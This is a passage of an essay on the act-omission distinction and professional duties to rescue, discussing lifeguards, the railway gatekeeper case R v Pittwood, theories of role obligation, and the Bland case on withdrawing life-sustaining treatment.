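# Professional duties to rescue and the act-omission distinction

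## Acts, omissions and duties that come with a job

The act-omission distinction is the view that causing a harm by acting is, other things equal, morally worse than letting the same harm happen. Many people hold some version of it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) observed that there is surely something wrong with people in rich countries who let others starve abroad, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food.

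A professional duty to rescue is a duty, attached to a job, to save people from serious harm. It requires more of the jobholder than morality requires of a passer-by. Doctors, lifeguards and police officers are the usual examples. When one of them stands by while somebody dies, "I only let it happen" doesn't sound like a defence. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the act-omission distinction fails in such cases and, if it does, what the job adds.

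### What the distinction compares

The words "other things equal" matter because many omissions are worse than many acts. In an example from the legal scholar Kate Greasley's *How Omissions Aren't Special* (2023), a parent who knowingly lets a child starve does something far worse than a parent who commits a minor assault. Greasley points out that this comparison doesn't test the act-omission distinction, since the harms differ so much in size. A fair test keeps the harm, the motive and the effort fixed and varies only whether the person acted.

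James Rachels devised the best-known test of this kind in 1975, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that if typical killings are worse, other features of those killings must explain it.

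Defenders of the distinction have two replies that bear on lifeguards. Frances Kamm grants that Smith and Jones look equally repellent, but considers what would be permissible if the child could still be saved only by harming the adult at fault. In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, she thinks it permissible to kill the adult who pushed the child under, but not permissible even to shoot off an arm of the adult who merely stood by. If she is right, the two wrongs differ. Warren Quinn's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that the distinction concerns how hard conduct is to justify, not how much blame a person deserves for unjustified conduct. Police officers may enter a home on grounds that would not excuse a neighbour, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. How hard conduct is to justify therefore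 need not match how much blame it deserves when unjustified, and people who are outraged at an idle lifeguard may be responding to only one of the two.

Bodily movement also does not settle whether someone did something or merely allowed it. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say that the actor allowed something else to spoil it. Steel (2019), in *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*, gives an example of the opposite kind. A donor who pays for a brain surgeon's operations by direct debit misreads a newspaper story about the surgeon and carelessly tells the bank to stop the payments. A patient dies because the money is missing. The donor has acted, but Steel thinks the law should treat the case like a failure to help. So the fact that a lifeguard stayed in the chair does not show that the lifeguard merely let something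 happen.

### Duties to everyone and duties to some

A general duty, which philosophers often call a natural duty, is one that everyone has towards everyone simply as persons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, a customer at a bar sees somebody slip poison into a stranger's drink and ought to warn the stranger. The customer is able to help because they are sitting close by, but they ought to help because the stranger is a person, and anyone else who had seen the poison would have the same duty.

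A special obligation is a duty that only some people owe to some others, because of a promise, a relationship or a role. ("Duty" and "obligation" mean the same thing here.) If a friend has given up alcohol for Lent and I have promised to remind him whenever he reaches for a drink, my promise is part of the basic explanation of why I must speak up. Special obligations are harder to separate from general duties, which everyone owes to everyone, than this example suggests. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, remarks that an account of special relationships has to exclude mere causal closeness. Otherwise every duty to help the person at the next table would be a special obligation.

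Role obligations are special obligations attached to a position in an institution, such as doctor or police officer. According to Michael Hardimon's definition in *Role Obligations* (1994), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the function of the role determines what the holder must do, and the role itself gives the requirement its moral force. Some philosophers explain that force by the holder's agreement to do the job, others by the value of the role.

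The duty of easy rescue, by contrast, is general. It is the duty to prevent serious harm to another person when the cost to oneself is small. Peter Singer gave the standard example in 1972, in a passage that Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, quotes at length. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes and save the child's life, so the walker ought to wade in. The walker need not know the child or hold any position at the pond. (Singer drew from the case a much more demanding principle about giving to distant strangers, which many people who accept the verdict on the pond reject.)

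Bauhn holds that a duty to rescue can require a person to accept a limited, temporary loss of the abilities needed to act at all, but not a total, permanent one. An opera singer who would catch cold and miss some performances must therefore still rescue the child. A rescuer who would end up paraplegic need not, although paraplegia is a lesser loss than the child's death. Exactly where the limit falls is open to argument, but any duty of *easy* rescue must have one.

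### The common-law rule

A person has no general duty to rescue a stranger under the common law, which judges in England and in countries that adopted the English system have built up case by case. Steel cites a 2018 judgment in which Lord Reed, of the UK Supreme Court, gave two stock examples of a "pure omission": a person who watches a blind man approach a cliff edge, and one who watches a child drown in a shallow pond. Neither onlooker is generally liable in negligence, the branch of law under which people claim compensation for careless harm. Criminal courts start from a similar position. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, described the rule as uniform across the common-law world and argued that judges should add a duty of easy rescue, limited to emergencies and to help that requires no significant sacrifice from the rescuer.

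Judges now often prefer to distinguish making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, the UK Supreme Court judges Leggatt and Burrows (2024) illustrate this with three claims against fire brigades that the Court of Appeal decided together in 1997. In Hampshire, firefighters turned off a sprinkler system, and the fire then spread and destroyed the building. In London, a crew left without inspecting the claimants' premises, where a fire later broke out. In West Yorkshire, a chapel burned down because the crew lacked water after some hydrants failed and they did not find others. Only the Hampshire brigade had to pay. The firefighters in all three cases were doing their jobs, so a rescuer's job does not by itself create a duty in negligence to the person in danger. The same principles apply to police forces and fire brigades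 as to private individuals.

The usual defence of the rule is based on freedom. Andrew Simester, whose account Greasley examines, notes that a ban on drowning other swimmers leaves a person free to do everything else at the beach, whereas a duty to save them rules out every other activity while it lasts. Greasley accepts that this is a reason against a sweeping duty to prevent harm, but replies that it has little weight when a single rescue would take a moment and save a life.

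Steel lists three standard exceptions to the rule in negligence, and the criminal law has close counterparts:

- Assumed responsibility. A person who has taken on the task of protecting somebody may be liable for failing to do it.
- A special relationship. Weinrib's list includes husbands and wives, ship's masters and crews, carriers and passengers, teachers and pupils, and employers and employees. In criminal law the plainest case is a parent's duty to feed a child.
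- A danger one has created. Someone who starts a fire, even by accident, must put it out or call the fire brigade. In *R v Evans*, a case Greasley discusses, a woman who had supplied her sister with heroin watched her die of an overdose through the night and called an ambulance too late. The court held her guilty of manslaughter.

Other lists include more categories. 39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) of *Tindall* adds special control over the source of a danger, and conduct that keeps someone else from stepping in. A lifeguard on duty fits most naturally under assumed responsibility. That classification establishes that the lifeguard had a duty to act, but it doesn't settle how breaching that duty compares morally with drowning someone.

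### The tourist and the lifeguard

Suppose a swimmer is in trouble close to shore in a calm sea, and a tourist who swims well and the lifeguard on duty are both watching. Each knows they could bring the swimmer in and suffer nothing worse than wet clothes, and each can see that nobody else is moving to help. Both stay where they are out of indifference, and the swimmer drowns.

The tourist has broken the duty of easy rescue and behaved very badly. Yet most people would judge the lifeguard more harshly, and the act-omission distinction cannot explain why, since neither of them acted. Bauhn explains that the lifeguard has a "relational duty", as do the child's parents at Singer's pond and anyone who pushed the child in. The passer-by has to step in only when these people cannot or will not. If they refuse, they are to blame both for failing the child and for leaving a stranger to make up for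 it. Greasley adds that on a packed beach it may be unclear to each sunbather that the rescue falls to *her*, whereas the lifeguard can have no such doubt.

All this shows that the job matters, but not that the act-omission distinction fails for lifeguards, because the tourist and the lifeguard both omit to rescue. To test the distinction, we also need a tourist and a lifeguard who each hold the swimmer's head under. Most people see a large moral difference between a tourist who drowns a swimmer and one who watches a swimmer drown. The claim at issue is that the difference between the two lifeguards is much smaller, or does not exist.

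Family cases lend the claim some support. Greasley compares a parent who intentionally starves a child with one who poisons the child, and finds them equally murderous. Foot likewise thought that a man may murder his child by starvation as surely as by poison. Greasley also compares a stranger who drowns a child with one who declines an easy rescue. Here the killer seems clearly worse, even if both want the child dead. Perhaps a lifeguard's relationship to a swimmer is somewhat like a parent's to a child. Even so, the claim that the distinction does not cover the lifeguard could mean at least three things.

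### Three readings of the claim

On what may be called the *conduct reading*, the role makes the omission something like an act. Greasley's treatment of the starving child supports this reading. She argues that the parent is bringing up a child atrociously, rather than doing nothing. An anaesthetist who fails to notice that a patient's oxygen pipe has come loose is practising medicine badly, and an air traffic controller who says nothing as two aircraft converge is directing traffic badly. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown would then be guarding the beach badly, much as a careless driver drives badly. The freedom argument is also weaker here, since nobody has to become a lifeguard and the duty only rules out doing the job in that way.

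The parallel between the lifeguard and the driver is imperfect. Weinrib argues that a driver who fails to brake has caused an injury and a bystander who fails to throw a rope has not, though each has omitted a simple movement, because the driver had already helped to create the danger. The danger of drowning existed whether or not the bystander was there. An idle lifeguard usually resembles the bystander by that test, except when a swimmer went in only because a lifeguard was watching. Kamm agrees that breaking a promise of help comes closer to killing when the promise has led someone into danger. It would also be circular to call the lifeguard's failure an act because it is so wrong, and then to explain the wrong by saying that the failure was an act.

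On the *separate-duty reading*, the lifeguard's failure to rescue is still an omission. The lifeguard lets the swimmer die, just as the tourist does, but breaks a role obligation to this swimmer in addition to the general duty of easy rescue that they both break. Bauhn's relational duties fit this reading, as does Kamm's example of a paid bodyguard who has a duty to save a drowning employer but fails to do so because the effort seems too great. Kamm regards this as less bad than refusing the same effort when it is needed to avoid drowning a stranger by one's own act. On her view, a contract makes letting die worse, but not as bad as killing.

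According to the *cost reading*, the role changes how much the rescuer must put up with. Bauhn says that professional lifeguards and bodyguards may have to risk even their lives, although no passer-by has to. Unlike the tourist, the lifeguard is not permitted to stay ashore when the sea is dangerous.

These readings give different answers when the details of the drowning change. If the sea is calm, someone who holds the conduct reading should judge the lifeguard who watches to be about as bad as the lifeguard who drowns the swimmer. On the separate-duty reading, the watching lifeguard is worse than the watching tourist but not as bad as the killer. The cost reading, taken alone, implies no difference between the two onlookers, because the rescue was easy enough that both were obliged to attempt it, so anyone who thinks the lifeguard is worse needs a further explanation.

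Suppose five swimmers are drowning, and the lifeguard can reach them in time only by driving a truck over a sunbather asleep on the track. Foot held that the driver of a runaway tram who must hit either five people or one should steer towards the one, because the driver will injure somebody either way and should do the least injury possible. If letting the five drown counted fully as killing them, the lifeguard would be in the tram driver's position and ought to run over the sunbather. The separate-duty reading forbids this. Foot wrote that even the strictest duty to give aid does not weigh like a duty not to injure, so a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. A supporter of the conduct reading could also avoid concluding that the lifeguard should kill the sunbather, but only by replacing the claim about acts with a weaker one. Borrowing Quinn's point, they could say that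 the role makes the omission as *blameworthy* as a killing but gives the lifeguard no new permission to kill.

When the sea is rough, the disagreement shifts to how much danger the lifeguard must accept. Kamm notes that a driver may have to take a very dangerous road to avoid running someone over, though the same danger would excuse the driver from setting out to rescue a dying person. If the lifeguard's omission is like a killing, that is enough to establish a duty to take serious risks. If it breaches a separate duty, the risk he must take depends on what that duty includes, and a pool attendant might have agreed only to keep watch and call for help. The separate-duty and cost readings are therefore compatible. Bauhn in effect accepts both, holding that the lifeguard has a duty of his own and that it may require him to swim out when the tourist could decently stay on the beach.

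## The level-crossing keeper: how a job can create duties to strangers

In 1902 an English court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a railway gatekeeper who had gone to lunch and left his gate open. Lawyers still cite the case, *Rex v Pittwood*, as authority that a worker's contract with an employer can create a duty to protect strangers.

Pittwood worked from a hut on the Somerset and Dorset Railway near Glastonbury, where a road crossed a single line that carried few trains. His job was to keep the gate shut whenever a train passed. At about a quarter to three on 18 July, a hay cart started across with several men aboard. The driver of an oncoming train saw the cart only when it was a few yards ahead, and he could not stop. The train killed a man named White and seriously injured another. Three others jumped clear. Pittwood told the coroner that about ten minutes before the collision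 he had opened the gate for a cart, propped it open and forgotten to shut it.

He argued in his defence that he had been inattentive but not criminally negligent, and that the road served neighbouring landowners rather than the public. He also argued that he owed his duty only to the railway company, which could dismiss him for neglecting the gate, and that White had no claim on him because they had no contract.

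Mr Justice Wright rejected all of this. He reasoned that the company paid Pittwood to keep the gate shut and protect the public, so Pittwood owed the duty to whoever used the crossing. A man could incur criminal liability, he held, by neglecting a duty taken on by contract. It didn't matter whose road it was, because the company had taken on the protection of everyone who crossed there. The judge also classed Pittwood's conduct as misfeasance (doing something wrongly) rather than nonfeasance (not doing it at all).

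Pittwood's argument about the contract was respectable at the time. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), the driver of a mail coach sued the man who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep it in repair. The driver lost. As Lord Atkin later explained in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the court accepted that only a party to the contract could sue. The Court of Appeal followed *Winterbottom* in 1905, in a decision that Lord Buckmaster relied on when he dissented in *Donoghue*. So three years after Pittwood's conviction, civil judges were still rejecting claims by injured strangers on much the same ground that he had argued in a criminal court.

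*Pittwood* is an imperfect test of whether a job can make an omission as bad as an act, because Pittwood himself propped the gate open and the danger came from his employer's trains rather than from a natural hazard such as the sea. A relief keeper who came on duty at half past two, found that somebody else had left the gate open, and sat down to eat without shutting it would not have opened the gate himself, but a court might well still convict him. Reed and Sarahne (2021), in *Anglo-American Perspectives on Omissions Liability*, describe the 1864 trial of a ship's captain who neither stopped nor lowered a boat when a sailor fell into the sea. The judge told the jurors that a death resulting directly from the neglect of a plain duty, "by law or contract", was a felonious homicide. Reed and Sarahne stress that the duty does not by itself establish causation. If White's horse had bolted and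 would have smashed through even a closed gate, the relief keeper would have neglected his duty without causing the death.

### Undertaking

The relief keeper agreed to do the job. An undertaking is an agreement, in words or by taking a post, to give a certain kind of help, and agreements are a familiar source of duties. But he made his agreement with the company. To explain why he also owed a duty to White, we have to distinguish the person who receives a promise from the people it is meant to benefit. A babysitter makes her promise to the parents, but if she goes home early and the child falls downstairs, she has wronged the child too. The keeper's promise was also meant to benefit other people. The company wanted the gate shut because people would otherwise die on the line, and he knew that when he took the job.

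Sometimes the person who receives a promise is also the person it protects. A Victorian law report in the archive of the Gosport Independent Panel, an inquiry into deaths at an English hospital, mentions *R v Marriott*, in which a jury convicted a man of the manslaughter of an elderly and infirm woman. The case illustrated that an express or implied undertaking can create a duty to an adult. The Student Lawyer's *Liability for Omissions* states the wider rule that lawyers now draw from *Pittwood*, that a contract may create criminal-law duties to people likely to be injured if a party fails to perform it. The rule covers the keeper's promise to shut the gate but not a promise to sweep out his hut, because an unswept hut is unlikely to injure anyone.

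The account has difficulty with cases in which the company releases the keeper from his promise. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the station is free once the friend says not to bother. Suppose the regular keeper is at his gate, with a train due and a cart approaching, when a manager tells him to leave the gate open and come and unload coal. The company has released him from his promise. If his duty to White came only from that promise, it has ended too, yet he plainly may not walk off without warning White.

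Some of what remains is the duty of easy rescue, since any passer-by would have to shout a warning. But the keeper seems to owe more than a passer-by does. For years he has let people treat the gate as a sign of whether the line is clear, and he should at least make sure they know that it no longer is one. Someone who thinks his duty comes from an undertaking could reply that, by standing at the gate every day, he also made a silent undertaking to the public, which the company cannot cancel. That may be right, but he has never spoken to most of these people, and the silent undertaking is believable because they had come to depend on him.

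### Reliance

Reliance means that people forgo other protection because they expect someone to help. A driver who trusts the gate does not climb down to look along the line, and so is worse off with an unreliable keeper than with none.

American judges have applied this reasoning to level crossings. In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (Hickenlooper, 1930), a train hit a gas company's truck at a busy crossing in Cleveland and injured a passenger, Stewart. The railway kept a watchman there, although no statute or ordinance required one. The watchman was in his shanty or just outside it, and gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew about the watchman and took his absence from the road as a sign that it was safe to cross. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment in Stewart's favour. The railway had been free never to employ a watchman, but because it had done so for a long time, it could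 not let the protection lapse without warning the people who relied on it.

An open gate may be an even clearer signal than an absent watchman. Treat, another American judge, held that people in a city may assume they can cross in complete safety when the gates are open and the watchman gives no warning. The Third Circuit's *Delaware, L. & W. R. v. Welshman* (1915) quotes an earlier ruling that a towerman who raises the gates tells a waiting driver that no train is within striking distance. On this view, Pittwood not only failed to protect White but also gave him false information by leaving the gate open, which is one way to explain the judge's word "misfeasance".

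Hickenlooper expressly left undecided the extent of the duty to a traveller who has never heard of the keeper. According to the summary on Casebriefs, a website for law students, the watchman's absence would probably not count as negligence towards that traveller as a matter of law, because there was no established duty and nobody had led the traveller to rely on anything. (A jury might still find the railway negligent for other reasons.) This is defensible as a rule about voluntary precautions by companies, but it gives the wrong answer about what the keeper owes. A small child who doesn't know what a railway gate is might wander up the road alone. She is relying on nothing, but a closed gate would physically stop her, and the keeper who leaves it open fails her at least as badly as he fails White.

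Perhaps her parents relied on the keeper on her behalf, letting her play outside because the company had put him there. That would explain his duty on most days, but not during the first hour of his first shift, when he must shut the gate even though nobody in the district has heard of him or changed any plans.

People can also rely on someone who owes them nothing. Suppose that a retired signalman sits by an unguarded crossing every afternoon and waves at the trains, and that carters have come to treat his wave as a warning. He has agreed to nothing and nobody pays him. If he knows that they depend on him, he should probably tell them before he stops, but he hasn't acquired the keeper's duty to be there. Reliance makes it worse for a keeper to neglect the gate, but it doesn't explain why guarding the gate was his task.

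### Assignment

An explanation that starts from general duties avoids the puzzle about the contract. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known version in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). His main subject was what citizens owe one another, but the reasoning also applies to jobs. On his account, everyone has a general duty to protect others from serious harm. If everyone tried to help everywhere at once, they would get in each other's way and some people would get no help. Hospital patients, for example, do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides their attention among all the patients. Institutions therefore assign parts of the task to particular people, and a special obligation is the part of the general duty that a person has been assigned.

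On Goodin's account, the keeper's duty was always a duty to White, because it is part of what everybody owes to everybody, and the company merely settled who would carry it out. The account therefore doesn't need to explain how a duty to the company became a duty to White. It also covers the wandering child and the first hour of the first shift. If the keeper faints, the general duty falls back on whoever is near enough to shut the gate.

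The weak point is the size of the burden. Suppose the crossing needs a guard for 3,600 hours a year and 600 adults live in the parish. If they took turns, each would owe six hours, which a modest general duty might require. It is sensible for one person to do the whole job, but that does not show why this man must work the 3,594 hours that would otherwise have fallen to his neighbours. If the parish council wrote to a shepherd who lived beside the line and told him that he was now the keeper, he could fairly answer that he had not agreed to it and that they were not paying him. The assignment looks like an imposition unless the keeper has undertaken the job.

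It is also doubtful that the keeper's task began as a duty everyone shared. A lifeguard protects swimmers from the sea, which is dangerous whether or not anyone opens a beach. The railway company, however, created the danger at the crossing by running trains over a road, and it had to take care not to kill people. The keeper performs the company's duty not to harm at least as much as the community's duty to help. This partly explains why his failure looks so much like an act, because a company that runs a train through an unguarded crossing and hits a cart has done more than let someone die. *Pittwood* therefore gives less support to a strict view of lifeguards than it might appear to.

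Most real keepers have undertaken the work, have people relying on them and hold an assignment, so the three grounds for their duty usually occur together, but each affects the duty differently. The purpose of the assignment explains why the keeper owes something to strangers who have never heard of him. His undertaking explains why he can owe so much more time and trouble than those strangers do, and reliance makes it worse for him to stop without notice.

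### Whether a role binds by itself

All three explanations base the keeper's duty on something other than his being the keeper. Michael Hardimon thinks this leaves out the role itself. The abstract of his *Role Obligations* on PhilPeople describes such obligations as central to morality. He defines them as moral requirements that get their force from the role and their content from its function. A gatekeeper's function is to prevent collisions, so if the gate falls off its hinges, he must stand in the road with a flag, even if his contract doesn't mention it.

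Hardimon rejects the view that people have role obligations only if they have voluntarily accepted them. Sons, sisters and citizens did not sign up for those positions, but he argues that their obligations can still be genuine if the role is "reflectively acceptable". A person tests this by stepping back and asking whether people ought to occupy the role. Even for jobs, which people do choose, he thinks an appeal to the contract leaves out something vital, which is how people identify with their roles. A keeper who sees himself as a keeper shuts the gate because that is what keepers do, and may never think about his contract. Sciaraffa, in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, develops the related idea that someone who identifies with a role has a reason to perform its duties because doing so gives the person meaning and self-determination. These ideas may describe conscientious keepers well,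 but a keeper who loathes the railway and works only for the wages also has to shut the gate, so White's claim can't depend on identification.

A. John Simmons replied to Hardimon in 1996 in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, whose abstract states that the voluntarist view is standard because it is true. Simmons distinguishes what an institution's rules require from what morality requires. A railway rule that assigns someone a task has, by itself, no more moral force than a club rule that obliges all left-handed people to pay a subscription. An institutional duty binds morally only when something outside the institution supports it, and for Simmons the usual support is that the holder freely accepted the position. His view easily handles the case of the shepherd who got the letter from the council.

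Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, doubts that a single explanation can cover how all roles create obligations. Some roles coordinate duties that people already had. A tax system, for example, gives citizens one way to perform part of their duty to help the poor. This is close to Goodin's account. Other roles specify what a general duty requires in a particular setting, as when university custom makes a moderately priced bottle of wine a proper way to thank a professor for a reference. Moreau also argues, more controversially, that a culture's stories about a role can create obligations. Her example is the water-keeper among the Métis, an Indigenous people in Canada, whose stories present women as kin to Mother Earth and guardians of the community's water.

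The explanation that matters most for rescuers concerns power and dependence. An army gives a commanding officer the maps and intelligence and requires her soldiers to obey her, so they cannot protect themselves as civilians can. She therefore owes them more protection than she owes a stranger, and more than a stranger who is well placed to help owes them. Moreau points out that the US army and navy treat this duty as one the officer cannot delegate, even to someone better placed to keep the soldiers safe. This is hard to reconcile with Goodin's division of labour, which would seem to favour reassigning the task to that person.

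Simmons could answer that the officer volunteered and that the duty came with the commission. To distinguish the accounts, we need an example of somebody who did not volunteer.

### The conscripted medic and the unjust war

Suppose the army drafts a nurse against her will and posts her to a field station as a medic. Her unit's soldiers carry no morphine or dressings because she has them all. On the first night, before anyone is hurt, she has a chance to slip away.

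On Simmons's view, her posting alone gives her no moral reason to stay. She has the general duties of any trained person who comes across a casualty, and if she starts treating someone she must not stop halfway, but nobody is hurt yet. If she owes the soldiers anything that night, it must be because leaving with the only medical supplies would endanger them, and she could avoid that by leaving the supplies behind.

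Hardimon's test gives an unclear answer because the result depends on whether we ask the nurse to reflect on being a medic or on being a conscript. People ought to fill the role of medic, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should be forced to fill it.

Moreau's account gives the strongest reason to stay. The soldiers depend on this medic because of how the army has organised their lives, and they depend on her just as much even though the army treated her badly. She can still object to her position. In a later article, *Objectionable Obligations* (2026), Moreau argues that a person can be bound by an obligation that arose from an injustice and still have a moral complaint about being bound by it. Such people are "caged in" because they act wrongly if they refuse and may help to perpetuate the injustice if they comply.

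This fits how many people would feel about the medic, but if dependence is enough, anyone with sufficient power can create duties for others by making third parties helpless. To guard against this, Moreau counts a role obligation as a moral one only if imposing it treats the holder's life as no less valuable than other people's. She admits that she does not know exactly which obligations pass this test, because she also thinks some genuine obligations demand great sacrifices.

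An unjust institution raises a different difficulty. Suppose an officer realises in mid-campaign that her side is fighting an unjust war. All three philosophers can agree that it would be wrong for her to fight on. A role that exists to prosecute such a war would presumably fail Hardimon's test, and Simmons would say that a promise to commit injustice does not bind. Moreau argues that the officer still cannot simply leave. She must lead her soldiers to safety, see that they have what they need to survive, explain her decision, and perhaps help them and their families later. This "moral remainder" of her original duty comes from the position in which the army put her and her soldiers, so it does not depend on the army's value.

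The same point applies to a level crossing. Suppose the trains carry prisoners to a forced-labour camp. The keeper has no duty to help them run on time, and may have a duty to stop them if he can. But while the trains are running, he must still keep villagers off the line. Simmons can accept this verdict by appealing to the general duty of rescue or to the keeper's earlier undertaking to protect the public. The verdict is a problem only for someone who thinks that workers' duties come entirely from the value of their institution.

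### What the role does to other reasons

Even if a role's duties are binding, it remains unclear how they combine with its holder's other reasons for acting. Russell (2025) compares three models in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*. To see how they differ, suppose the railway requires the gate to stay shut from the moment a bell announces a train until the train has passed. The bell has rung, but the keeper can see the train standing at a signal half a mile away. A doctor drives up on the way to a patient who is bleeding to death.

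On the *balancing model*, the role gives the keeper new reasons but removes none. He weighs the patient's life against the risk of a collision and the value of having keepers who follow rules, and he probably opens the gate. On the *shielding model*, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and outside considerations no longer bear on what its holder should do, so the keeper leaves the gate shut. The *filtering model*, which Russell defends, lies between them. The role excludes some reasons from the keeper's decision and leaves others in. He may not open the gate because a farmer is in a hurry, even if opening it would do more good than harm on that occasion. Whether he may open it to save a life depends on whether the role excludes that reason too.

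Russell takes the idea of an exclusionary reason from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong those reasons are. In Raz's example, a soldier ordered to commandeer a tradesman's van should obey without deciding for himself whether taking it is a good idea. But he should refuse an order to torture the van's owner, because military authority doesn't exclude the reasons against torture.

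Russell's main argument against balancing draws on a real dispute over a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. In November 2007, inspectors found that the reactor lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps, and Linda Keen, the head of the nuclear safety regulator, kept it closed. The reactor was one of a handful in the world that made medical isotopes, and hospitals soon ran short of them for scans and cancer treatment. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit under international standards. When ministers pressed her to reopen the reactor, she answered that her job was nuclear safety and that she had no authority to consider the isotopes. Parliament then overruled her unanimously. Russell assumes that Parliament weighed the risks correctly but still thinks that Keen was right to refuse, whereas the balancing model implies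 that she should have given way.

The example is persuasive partly because Parliament could weigh what Keen left out. Russell concedes that the case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. That concession matters for rescuers because, while a regulator can leave the supply of isotopes to politicians, nobody else at the crossing can open the gate for the doctor, and the patient will be dead before anyone can appeal to the railway's directors. A role's exclusions seem strongest when somebody else can act on the reasons its holder has to ignore.

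Russell's harder case involves two lawyers in New York State, Frank Armani and Francis Belge. In 1973 their client Robert Garrow, who was charged with murder, told them that he had killed two other teenagers and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers found the bodies and kept the secret for months while the victims' parents begged for news. David Luban, a legal philosopher who favours the balancing model, tried to defend them by appealing to the importance of confidentiality. His critics answered that an anonymous tip to the police would have done the legal system hardly any damage. Russell thinks that the lawyers' role probably obliged them to set the parents' grief aside, and that they felt so uneasy because the reasons they excluded were still strong. No life was at stake by then. If one of the teenagers had been alive, the case for silence would have been far weaker, and the American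 Bar Association's current model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death.

The model also allows for roles that merely permit their holders to ignore certain reasons. Russell's example is the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, who may be within his rights to disregard the harm that cigarettes do but can still be criticized for doing so whenever it suits him. Arthur Applbaum, another defender of balancing, rejects filters because people in roles are still persons and face every reason that persons face. Russell replies that judging what a role excludes is itself a moral judgment, and that people commit themselves *as persons* when they take on the role. That reply applies less well to the conscripted medic, who made no such commitment.

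### Saving one person instead of two

Pittwood had agreed to protect everyone who used the crossing, whereas a bodyguard agrees to protect one person, possibly at the expense of others. Suppose that two strangers are drowning on one side of a boat and the bodyguard's client is drowning on the other. She can reach either side just as easily, but she can't reach both in time. If she had no connection with any of them, many philosophers would say that she should save the two, since this would prevent more harm without requiring a greater sacrifice from her.

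Frowe (2019), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, argues that an agreement can make an exception to this duty. In her terms, a rescuer "preferentially saves" if she knowingly fails to minimise harm among the people in danger when minimising it would have required no greater sacrifice from her. Frowe thinks rescuers may sometimes do this because we have reason to respect the agreements people make in pursuit of their own ends. The bodyguard may therefore save her client and let the two strangers drown. The argument does not permit her to drown them in order to reach him, so it leaves the act-omission distinction intact.

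The strangers can object that they never agreed to anything, and that two people cannot normally cancel what one of them owes to a third. A man who owes his neighbour money still owes it if he promises the same money to his brother. Frowe's argument works only if the strangers' claim to rescue was weaker than a debt from the start, and limited by what the rescuer and others may do with their own lives. She partly supplies that premise in a later book, where she bases the duty to rescue on the limits of our duty to use ourselves as a means to other people's benefit, and considers what follows for agreements to save.

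Assignment would not easily justify the same permission. Goodin's account justifies favouring one person when a system of such arrangements protects people better overall, as it does when each patient has a doctor. Private bodyguards for those who can afford them seem unlikely to meet that test. If the bodyguard is permitted to favour her client, it is because she undertook to protect them.

A private promise would not permit a gatekeeper to put one person ahead of others on the crossing. Suppose he has promised his brother to look out for the brother's cart, and one afternoon two carts are stuck on different parts of the line, with his brother alone in one and three strangers in the other. The keeper can reach only one cart before the train does. A passer-by might perhaps be forgiven for running to his own brother. But the keeper had already agreed to protect whoever was on the crossing,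 so he was not free to sell or give anyone a prior claim on that protection.

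## The doctor at the bedside: ending treatment and letting die

A gatekeeper's duty to the public ends when the railway closes the line, but it is harder to say when a doctor's duty to keep a patient alive ends. The leading English case is *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

Anthony Bland was seventeen when he went to watch Liverpool play football at Hillsborough on 15 April 1989. The crowd crush there punctured his lungs and interrupted the supply of oxygen to his brain. He lost all higher brain function and could not see, hear or feel anything. His brain stem still worked, so he breathed unaided and his eyes opened. Doctors call this condition a persistent vegetative state. Because he could not swallow, a pump sent liquid food through a tube from his nose to his stomach. Two nurses spent four to five hours a day looking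 after him.

By August Bland's consultant, Dr Howe, was certain he would never improve. Howe wanted to stop the feeding and withhold antibiotics, after which Bland would die within about two weeks. The family agreed. But the coroner dealing with the Hillsborough deaths warned Howe that he might face prosecution, so the hospital trust asked the courts to declare in advance that stopping would be lawful. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland because he could not speak for himself, argued that stopping would be murder. He lost in three courts. All five judges in the House of Lords ruled for the hospital, though several were plainly unhappy with the reasoning they had to use.

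### Why stopping counted as an omission

Nobody could deny that the whole point of stopping the feeding was to bring about Bland's death, as Lord Browne-Wilkinson observed. The dispute was about whether the doctors would be doing anything that could count as killing. James Munby, the Official Solicitor's barrister, argued that ending the feeding was a positive act, like cutting a mountaineer's rope or a deep-sea diver's air pipe.

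Browne-Wilkinson replied that the staff could leave the tube where it was and stop filling it, which nobody would call an act. A hospital could likewise fit a ventilator with a timer that had to be reset every twelve hours, and let the time run out. He thought it would be intolerable to make so much depend on such fine differences. Lord Lowry added that if stopping treatment were worse in law than never starting it, a doctor who tried a treatment to see whether it would help would be worse off than one who never tried it.

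These arguments show that pulling out the tube and failing to refill it deserve the same verdict, but not which verdict. Someone could fully accept the timer argument and conclude that letting the timer run out is murder too.

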